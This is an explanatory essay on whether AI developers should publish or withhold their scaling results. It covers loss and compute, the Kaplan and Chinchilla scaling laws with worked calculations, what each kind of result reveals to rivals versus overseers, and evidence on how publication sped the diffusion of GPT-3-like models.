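# Whether AI developers should withhold or disclose their scaling results

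## What scaling results are and who wants them

A scaling result is a measurement of how an AI model's performance changes with its size or with the computing power, data or method used to train it. Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, routinely make these measurements to plan their next models. People inside and outside these companies disagree about who else should see the results. Publishing them may help a rival build a stronger model sooner, but withholding them may leave everyone outside the company unable to anticipate a jump in capability.

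### Compute, loss and base models

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, used to turn text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next get a higher probability. This produces a base model, which developers then train further to make an assistant or an agent, for instance by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says roughly that pretraining supplies the knowledge and the later training makes it accessible.

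Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for estimating it. For each token of training text, predicting the token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes compute C ≈ 6 × N × D. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens needs about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

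Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, averaged per token. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". If each word is one token, there are three predictions to score, because the first word has nothing before it. Suppose the model gives "really" a probability of 10% after "I", "like" 30% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The penalty for each word is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, which gives 2.30, 1.20 and 3.00. The loss is the average of these, 2.17. A better model might give "chocolate" 10%, which would lower the loss to 1.94. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero.

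The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity itself is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 8.7, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among nine equally likely words. Press reports tend to confuse the two. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives "perplexity" scores of about 0.99 for an old OpenAI model and under 0.8 for the newest. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so these figures must be log-perplexities.

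A loss figure means little by itself because it depends on the test text and on how the developer's software splits that text into tokens. For this reason, Kaplan and colleagues warn that some constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning. Two companies' losses are comparable only if they use the same test text and tokenization. Loss also doesn't measure success at any task, although Raschka finds it striking how well it still correlates with how good models seem in use.

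### Predicting a large run from small ones

A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it wants to predict the result beforehand. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, made this look feasible. They trained many models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell as a power law in each of model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Some trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, had little effect on loss within a wide range.

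A power law in compute has the form L = k/C^s, where L is the loss, C is the compute, and k and s are constants that the developer fits to its measurements. Taking logarithms gives log L = log k − s × log C, which is a straight line with slope −s on a chart with logarithmic axes. Kaplan and colleagues put s at about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP and measures losses of 3.50, 3.12 and 2.78. On logarithmic axes these points lie on a straight line, and extending it predicts a loss of 1.97 for a run of 10^24 FLOP. The three small runs together use about a thousandth as much compute as the large one. In practice the line has to flatten somewhere, because no amount of compute makes text perfectly predictable. The formula in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) therefore includes a constant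 for the loss that can never be removed, and only the rest of the loss follows the straight line. OpenAI used this formula to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's size, data or compute. Each law holds for one training method. A better method gives a different law, usually one that predicts lower loss for the same compute. Researchers usually express the gain as algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute the new method needs to reach the same performance. If the old method took 4 × 10^23 FLOP to reach some loss and the new one takes 10^23, the gain is fourfold. Someone who knows only how much compute went into a model cannot see this gain.

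### The formula and the recipe

Compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. The compute-optimal recipe is the split that gives the lowest loss. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending extra compute mostly on size, so that ten times the budget would go to a model about 5.5 times larger trained on 1.8 times as much data. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this conclusion led to very large models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

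Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. This team, at Google's sister company DeepMind, trained over 400 models and described their losses with one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is again the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since a writer could nearly always have chosen another word. A/N^a is the penalty for limited model size, and B/D^b is the penalty for limited training data. A and B scale the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly each one shrinks as the model or the dataset grows.

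Two DeepMind models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla, which the team built to test its theory, used about the same compute but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later estimated the constants as L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366. For Gopher, this gives a size penalty of about 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.13, for a total loss of 2.00. For Chinchilla, the penalties are about 0.08 and 0.075, for a total of 1.97. Gopher was too big for the amount of text it was trained on. The difference in loss is only 0.03, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%.

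The resulting recipe is to grow model size and data in equal proportion, so that ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. In practice that is around 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the disagreement with the earlier advice partly to the learning rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the parameters smaller over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was. They had also drawn their conclusions from smaller models. Neither recipe includes the cost of running the model after training, so a developer that expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model for longer than the newer recipe recommends.

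The constants in the example come from Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, because DeepMind's original constants were wrong. The Epoch team did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the results of about 240 training runs by reading the position and colour of each dot on a chart in the published paper. DeepMind's fitted formula did not match these results. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's two other methods gave 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. DeepMind's researchers then confirmed that their fitting procedure had stopped too early. Either side of the argument about publication can cite this episode, because outsiders found an error that DeepMind had missed, and they did so by recovering most of the data behind a single coloured chart.

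### Who wants the results

The developer needs scaling results for its own planning. It can also gain by publishing them, since researchers like to work where others can see and check what they do. Its rivals would like to know which recipe works and how far ahead the developer is. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), concedes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing his company's losses "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand".

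Forecasters want to know whether progress is speeding up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used the same OpenAI figures to calculate that loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Nobody outside OpenAI could have made this calculation a week earlier. All three work at METR, which independently evaluates AI models.

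Regulators often have difficulty with compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a law or policy applies to a model. As methods improve, a model below the threshold can match one that would have been above it when the law was written, and regulators need figures on algorithmic efficiency to notice. Safety researchers want scaling results so that they have time to prepare for more capable models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report supports their case, arguing that some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment. The public has an interest in whether someone who does not work for the developer has checked the results, even though most people will never read a loss curve.

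The argument for withholding scaling results is that publishing them can help rivals advance faster. A developer learns what works by spending compute on experiments, many of which fail, and a rival that reads the result can skip the failures. Even a curve published without the method behind it may convince rivals that a line of research is worth pursuing. If several companies then reach very powerful models earlier than they otherwise would, there is less time to learn how to control such models, and every company has more reason to hurry. This is a capabilities hazard, meaning the risk that a piece of information helps others build more powerful AI sooner than is safe. A developer cannot take back a published result, so on this view it should withhold results when in doubt.

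People who favour disclosure answer that a jump in capability appears in a developer's measurements before it appears in products. A developer knows the loss of a base model before later training is complete, let alone before release. If it keeps the figure to itself, forecasters go on extending an old trend, regulators leave their thresholds unchanged, and safety researchers prepare for the wrong model. The only people who know better work for the company that stands to gain from continuing development. Secrecy may also let unused or unshared methods accumulate, creating an algorithmic overhang that could later cause a sudden jump in capability. Developers who wanted to slow down together would also need a number they could all check.

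A developer has four choices. It can publish the result in full, with enough about the method for others to repeat the work. It can publish in part, for example by giving the loss but not the compute, or by releasing a redacted document. It can disclose in confidence, showing the evidence to a named party under agreed terms while keeping it from the public and from rivals. That party might be an evaluator, a government office or conceivably another developer. Or it can withhold the result altogether. A developer can also combine these choices, for example by publishing a curve and showing one evaluator the method behind it.

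### From open papers to closed reports, and partway back

Between 2020 and 2022 the leading developers published scaling results more or less as academics would. Kaplan and colleagues published their exponents, constants and training settings. (Jared Kaplan and his co-author Dario Amodei later helped to found Anthropic.) Hoffmann and colleagues included a table that any competitor could use, listing the recommended amounts of compute and text for models of up to ten trillion parameters, far larger than any that existed at the time.

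The change came in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training compute, data or method, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI said it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness, so confidential disclosure was an option from the start. By 2026, Raschka could refer to "the closed labs" as a familiar category.

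OpenAI resumed publishing some of its scaling results on 22 November 2026, when a post by Pachocki gave the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Raschka called this rare transparency, but added that he would still love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Pachocki's stated purpose was pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances, usually through a limit that several developers share. He wants companies to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, but Stanciuc reports that he does not say where the first limit should sit or when it should start. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and the other frontier developers to publish their figures too, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026). He would accept numbers that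 can't be compared across companies at first, because he most wants to see how they change from one model to the next within a single family.

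## What each kind of scaling result gives away

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released a chart of the company's pretraining loss over time in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had published a formula and a table of recommended model sizes in 2022. A rival could use the DeepMind paper to plan a better training run, but not the Anthropic chart. Anyone deciding who may see a result should therefore first ask what kind of result it is.

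The table sorts scaling results into six kinds, listed in order of increasing detail up to the full recipe. The link from loss to capabilities comes last because it concerns what a loss means, not how to reach it. An overseer here is anyone outside the company who has to anticipate or limit its models, such as a regulator or a forecaster. Hyperparameters are the settings a developer chooses for a training run, such as the learning rate. Ablations are experiments that remove or change one ingredient at a time to see what it contributes.

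| Scaling result | What a rival could do with it | What an overseer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Statement that a trend continues | Keep investing in pretraining with more confidence | Stop planning for a plateau |
| 2. Loss by date | Judge the developer's pace and the timing of its runs | Notice an acceleration |
| 3. Loss against training compute | Estimate how much better the developer's method is | Tell better methods from bigger budgets |
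| 4. Fitted exponents and the allocation rule | Split its own compute well without running the experiments | Predict the loss of models not yet trained |
| 5. Full recipe, with data mixture, hyperparameters and ablations | Copy the method and skip the failures | Repeat the work and check the claims |
| 6. Link from loss to specific capabilities | Decide which loss is worth paying for | Prepare for a capability before a model has it |

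### Statements and dated losses

A rival learns more from the bare statement that pretraining is still worthwhile if it had doubted this. During 2025 many outsiders thought pretraining had stalled, while Raschka kept arguing that it was merely boring compared with reinforcement learning. A developer with disappointing results might take such a statement from OpenAI as a reason to continue, but it would still have to work out how to get better ones. An overseer learns even less, because the statement gives no rate of improvement and a company seeking investors would be tempted to make it whatever its measurements showed.

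An overseer can use dated losses to calculate how fast the loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, with the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the bend and about 0.156 a year after it.

Competitors can study the same chart. In Don't Worry About the Vase, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining losses despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress between them must have come almost entirely from training after pretraining. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A competitor can therefore tell where OpenAI's gains came from and when that changed, but nothing on the chart would help it achieve the same gains.

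An overseer also can't tell from the chart why the loss began to fall faster. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, thinks the explanation is fairly ordinary: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and then, around March 2026, it applied two years of research at once in a model code-named Spud. The dates and losses would also fit an acceleration caused by AI systems doing more of the research, which, unlike a burst of catching up, might not end.

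The measurements are also in doubt. Mowshowitz says that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which Mowshowitz considers possible but unlikely.

The two companies' charts can't show which company is ahead. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan warns readers to compare only the shapes of the curves, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

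### Loss against compute

A chart with compute on the horizontal axis lets readers distinguish gains from a better method from gains from more compute. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) contains several such charts. Magic, a startup building coding agents, plotted the losses of its own models and of four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. It measured loss in bits per byte of text instead of per token, so differences in tokenization don't affect the comparison.

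A Magic model trained with 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP had a loss of 0.202 on private code. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, reached the same loss with 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP. Magic estimates from its fitted curve that its method needs 48 times less compute. The company did not disclose the method. It replaced its models' sizes and token counts with dashes, and it attributes the gain to "tens of changes" in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data curation without specifying them.

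A rival can still learn that an improvement of this size exists, which is a reason to look for one. It can also estimate the gains from more compute under Magic's method. Increasing compute 14-fold, from 1.12 × 10^22 to 1.58 × 10^23 FLOP, lowered the loss on code by 9%, but the next tenfold increase lowered it by only 4%.

A regulator may need only the chart. A law with a compute threshold of 10^24 FLOP would have covered DeepSeek's model and missed a Magic model that predicts code equally well. The regulator can see this without knowing any of Magic's changes, whereas a rival that wants the 48-fold saving has to discover them. But the regulator can't check the figure, because the test text is private. An outside company, Fireworks, confirmed the scores of the comparison models but not those of Magic's own.

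OpenAI's chart has no compute axis, but readers could add one from figures published elsewhere. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to publish how much compute they used to train each model, which they already know and could share immediately. From that number alone, readers would mainly learn a developer's budget. But OpenAI has already published the losses of 13 models, so if it also published their training compute, readers could draw the chart that Raschka asked for. A developer therefore has to judge each new number together with everything it has already published.

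A single efficiency figure can also mislead, because a method's saving may depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and a factor of 4 at 10^25. A rival that tried the method in a small run would see a 10% gain and might drop it. If it had seen published curves with and without the method moving apart as compute grows, it would know to persist. Otherwise, it could learn this only by paying for large runs.

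Davidson has a different reason for wanting companies to publish data on how they measure such gains. He is asking whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway progress without more chips, which would be harder if the best methods show their advantage only in very large runs. In this case, the forecaster and the rival want the same pair of curves. A developer could publish the curves without naming the method, which would help the forecaster more than the rival, although the rival would still know that something worth finding appears only at scale.

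### What the Chinchilla formula was worth

Once a developer publishes the fitted constants of a scaling law, anyone can estimate the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. For the formula L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, Hoffmann and colleagues' paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

- Size penalty: 406.4 / (2.8 × 10^11)^0.34 = 0.0521
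- Data penalty: 410.7 / (3 × 10^11)^0.28 = 0.2511
- Predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 = 1.993

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

- Size penalty: 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.0835
- Data penalty: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.1632
- Predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

Now suppose a developer had never heard of Chinchilla and wanted to reach its loss by building a bigger Gopher with the same proportions. It would multiply both the parameters and the tokens by some factor k. The size penalty would shrink by k^0.34 and the data penalty by k^0.28, so the developer needs the k for which

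0.0521/k^0.34 + 0.2511/k^0.28 = 0.2466

The right-hand side is the sum of Chinchilla's two penalties. The equation is easiest to solve by trial and error. With k = 2 the left-hand side is 0.2480, slightly too high, and with k = 2.1 it is 0.2445, too low. The answer is k = 2.04, which gives a model with about 571 billion parameters trained on about 612 billion tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the enlarged Gopher would need k², or about 4.2, times as much compute as the original.

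With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, k is only 1.52 and the enlarged Gopher needs 2.3 times the compute. Part of the difference arises because DeepMind's paper rounded the fitted value of b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset of 10^11 tokens.

| Constants | Loss of Gopher | Loss of Chinchilla | k | Compute needed, relative to Gopher | Compute needed, relative to Chinchilla |
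|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 1.993 | 1.937 | 2.04 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.967 | 1.921 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.000 | 1.974 | 1.52 | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The last column is lower because Chinchilla used slightly more compute than Gopher, 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP against 5.0 × 10^23, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

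Even on the corrected figures, a company about to build a larger version of Gopher could have halved its compute by following the paper's rule. DeepMind had trained over 400 models to find that rule. How many months a rival gained from the paper depends on how soon it would have worked out the rule itself.

The rival didn't need accurate constants either. For Gopher's budget, DeepMind's faulty fit recommended a model with only 40 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens. Under the corrected formula, that model would have a loss of 1.978, hardly worse than Chinchilla's 1.974. Loss changes very little near the best split between parameters and tokens, so a rough rule captures nearly all of the benefit. But a forecaster who used the printed constants to estimate how much the new recipe had saved would have got 4.2 instead of 2.3, which is about 80% too high. Publishing the rule of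 thumb while withholding the exact fit would therefore be a poor compromise, because it would hinder forecasters considerably and rivals hardly at all.

All of this holds near the scale of DeepMind's experiments. For runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. They also mention that researchers at DeepSeek found a lower ratio to be better with higher-quality training data. A company planning a very large run would still have to do some experiments of its own, whatever DeepMind had published.

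### The full recipe

A rival who has the full recipe can copy it instead of relying on estimates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to find out which parts of a recipe matter most. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one openly published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. The 2019 dataset had about 9 billion tokens, almost entirely from web pages linked from Reddit. The newer datasets draw on far more of the internet and use trained classifiers to select useful text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would not fairly compare models trained on different data.

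At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while six years of better model design and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could have had one without the other. If the same were true of frontier models, a company that withheld its architecture but described how it filters its data would be disclosing the more valuable information.

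An improvement found in small models may not carry over to large ones. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have capacity to spare for mediocre text. They also think the model improvements were valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible by keeping them from breaking down, which an experiment with small models can't measure. The company Magic also found that many things that improve tiny models don't improve big ones. It tests a change by training three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and checking whether the fitted curve predicts a benefit at full scale. Published ablations would reveal the results of many such tests, including the failures, so a rival could avoid the expense of repeating them.

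An overseer has much less use for this detail. Raschka expects some future gains to come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to put in the training mix. That percentage could be valuable to a competitor, but a forecaster who already knows the resulting loss and compute would learn little from it. An overseer would need the recipe only to check figures they doubt or to find out what explains them. Patel and Han could do their study only because others had published complete recipes and datasets. The recipe is therefore the hardest kind of result to publish, and also the one a sceptical evaluator would most want to see in confidence.

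### From loss to capabilities

A regulator can't interpret a loss of 0.76 without knowing what a model with that loss can do. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the capabilities that Pachocki linked to particular losses. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

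An overseer can combine this with the rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated, 0.156 a year. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take between four and five months. The forecast is crude, but it gives a regulator a date to be ready by, and it requires no knowledge of how OpenAI trains its models.

A rival would find the same statement harder to use. It can already test its own finished models for mathematical ability. It might like to know whether a more expensive base model would be worth the money, but OpenAI's numbers are of limited use for this because OpenAI measured them on its own private code. A rival can't tell which of its models would score 0.70. This protection would disappear if the companies adopted a common test, as they would have to for a shared limit on loss.

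Capability also depends on more than loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In Magic's figures, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 had a lower loss than DeepSeek V4 Pro on worked solutions to mathematical problems (0.619 against 0.678), but it solved only 27% of a set of competition problems, while DeepSeek's model solved 65%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's later training was weaker.

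Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the size of this effect over time. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, an overseer who sees only the pretraining loss misses about half of the progress and also needs measurements of reinforcement learning.

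### What readers recover from a chart

OpenAI has published some measurements of reinforcement learning but left out the most useful numbers. When it announced o1, its first reasoning model, it showed two charts of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The score rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute the model used on each problem in the other, but neither compute axis had any numbers.

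Ord worked out the slopes anyway. Both axes were logarithmic, with tick marks that crowd together before each power of ten, so he could see without labels that each chart covered almost exactly a hundredfold range. A hundred times more thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, Ord calculated, going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times the compute.

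He then checked this against a chart from the launch of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, in which a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88% on another version of the same test. By removing the numbers, OpenAI hid the absolute amounts of compute, which a rival would need to estimate OpenAI's budget, but not the relative return on the two ways of using more compute, which interests both rivals and forecasters.

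DeepMind gave away more, apparently by accident. Its chart of training runs was a vector graphic, which stores each dot's exact coordinates and fill colour. Besiroglu and colleagues used a program to recover the data, reading the losses to within about 0.01 from the chart's 256-shade colour scale. The unrounded constants were easier to find because DeepMind's researchers had left them in comments in the paper's source file, which anyone could download.

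Names and dates can be revealing too. METR published a chart of Anthropic's models that gave the unreleased ones labels such as "Model 4". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the anonymous models had the same dates as public ones, and took them to be different versions of the same pretrained models. Model 4 looked like a member of Anthropic's Mythos family because of its timing and high score. gw similarly used the labels on OpenAI's loss chart to guess that Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were five to six months apart. These are guesses, but a competitor who knows more about the industry could probably make better ones.

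A developer can prevent some of these disclosures before it publishes. An image made of pixels would have made DeepMind's data harder to extract precisely, and deleting the comments from a source file takes a minute. An axis without tick marks would have made Ord's reading harder. Dates are harder to leave out because an overseer needs them to calculate a rate, but a competitor can use them to work out when the developer trains its models.

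## How much publication speeds up other developers

Competitors can learn something from almost any published scaling result, but the harm depends on how much time they save. A company that would have made the same discovery a month later saves a month at most, but one that would never have looked for it could save years. To estimate the harm, a developer has to judge what its rivals would have found on their own, and how soon.

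### The case for a hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of his categories fit scaling results. A data hazard comes from detailed specifications, such as the blueprint of a weapon or, here, a full training recipe. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable developer can work out alone, such as the idea that loss keeps falling predictably as compute grows. Bostrom's example is the atomic bomb. Once one country has shown that a bomb is possible, others are more likely to succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something already public, as when a famous company repeats a finding that most people had overlooked.

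A published result saves rivals the cost of experiments and can help them raise money. A scaling law is an unusually good argument for a large budget because researchers can use it to tell executives or investors roughly what loss a run costing a hundred times more will reach. If rivals advance faster for either reason, the leading developer has less time to slow down for safety before they catch up.

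Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* gives an example of why this margin matters. Suppose making an advanced AI system safe takes six months of work after the system is otherwise complete. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and still be ahead. A developer whose nearest rival is only three months behind can do it only by giving up the lead, possibly to someone who will skip it. A developer with a small lead could also lose it by adopting safety measures that make its system slower or less capable. Bostrom adds that safety researchers would probably share most of their work anyway, so more openness would speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

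Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, worry about the number of competitors as well as their speed. Even if 90% of the groups trying to build very powerful AI are careful, the careless 10% may be the most likely to deploy it, and a public paper helps them as much as it helps the others. They admit that their argument relies on the leading developers being fairly responsible. The extra months a leader gains by withholding results don't improve safety if it would spend them building an even more capable model.

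Publication can help other developers catch up with the leader without making the most advanced AI arrive any earlier. Bostrom expects somewhat greater openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development, and he gives more weight to its effect of making the race closer. Wasil and colleagues also expect stricter publication policies to delay advanced AI only slightly. A developer that considers only whether its paper will make a dangerous capability arrive sooner will therefore miss much of the harm that concerns these researchers.

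### How GPT-3 spread

Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities, provides the most detailed evidence. It traces how nine models similar to GPT-3 came about. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful deliberate replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, took 23 months. It was also the first equally good model whose parameters outside researchers could obtain.

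For most organisations, the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3 was compute, followed by engineering expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute for GPT-3, including preliminary experiments and failures, while Meta spent about $6 million on its replica two years later. Much of the saving came from better chips, but Cottier also credits published insights and open-source software.

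Google and DeepMind, by contrast, already had the chips, engineers and data. According to Cottier, they seemed to lack the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and that the benefits of scale were so predictable. This is almost exactly what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, and scaling results conveyed the idea. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either one, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months.

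*Drivers of large language model diffusion* gives his reasoning and also estimates that knowing about GPT-3 sped up the scaling work at DeepMind and Google by six months, again with an interval of one to 18 months. Part of his evidence is that GPT-3 came earlier than people in the field would have expected. He made three estimates of how much earlier: 25 months based on the average trend in training compute, two months after accounting for how often leading models lie well above that trend, and 12 months based on a remark by one researcher. Weighted at 30%, 50% and 20%, these average about 11 months. That average is fragile because the first two estimates use the same data but differ by almost two years.

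DeepMind also had its own plans to scale up language models. Geoffrey Irving, who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues had begun this work soon after he arrived, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier could not tell whether this push came from inside knowledge, the published paper or the excitement that followed. The excitement peaked after people began posting demonstrations made with OpenAI's commercial service, not when the paper appeared. Withholding the paper while selling access to the model would therefore have left much of the idea hazard in place.

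Some researchers concerned about AI risk considered the GPT-3 paper more dangerous than the model, because it showed so many people what scale could do. Others have gone further and blamed the present race on publicity for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that bigger models trained on more data would keep becoming more capable. Their own timeline weakens the case against scaling papers in particular, because the papers had been public for more than two years when ChatGPT, a product, convinced many of the remaining doubters.

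Published technical details mattered less than the idea, at least to the largest companies. Cottier estimates that knowing all of GPT-3's hyperparameters saved a replicator around 8% of its compute. If OpenAI had also released its training code, the volunteer group EleutherAI might have finished its own model two months sooner, but Meta only two weeks sooner. Withholding the code created work for others until researchers at the chip company Nvidia released software for the same purpose, which Meta, EleutherAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs all used. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" for this process, in which several organisations each publish a missing piece until others can build a model that its original developer kept closed. Withholding one piece therefore delays others only until somebody else publishes an equivalent.

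### Who benefits from a more efficient method

The Chinchilla rule offered rivals a real saving in compute. Cottier calculates that training an equivalent of GPT-3 by this rule costs about a third as much, in line with the twofold to fourfold savings for an enlarged Gopher. It is harder to establish how many companies obtained the saving. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) estimate that switching from the earlier advice of Kaplan and colleagues to Chinchilla gave a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. But they had to assume that developers followed the old advice before switching to the new. For many models, nobody outside the company knows whether that happened, and a developer that had ignored the old advice would have gained less.

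The saving also grows with the size of the run. The two recipes give similar results at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but the gap widens in larger runs, so a company planning an enormous run gained a great deal from the better recipe and a university group training small models gained almost nothing. Gundlach and colleagues think this is typical of the most important advances. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to Chinchilla's proportions and the earlier move from recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers at Google and DeepMind published both. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Publishing the average scaling result may therefore be fairly harmless,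 but a rare one helps rivals more than all the others together.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two consequences of any gain in efficiency. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that each developer gets a better model for the same money. This includes the biggest spenders, so they can stay ahead even as other developers reach their previous level.

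Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and the leader discovers a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of four. While the method is secret, the leader's run is equivalent to one of 4 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method, 40 times the follower's. After publication both have the method, and the ratio falls back to ten. The follower is still behind, but it can now train a model that would previously have required four times as much compute. If such a model can help someone build a weapon, it may not matter that the leader has a better one.

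Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone has equal access to new methods, roughly as they would if everyone published. They acknowledge that proprietary advances widen the gap between leaders and followers, but they expect followers to catch up on tasks where extra performance stops being useful, since a leader gains nothing from a better method once its model is good enough.

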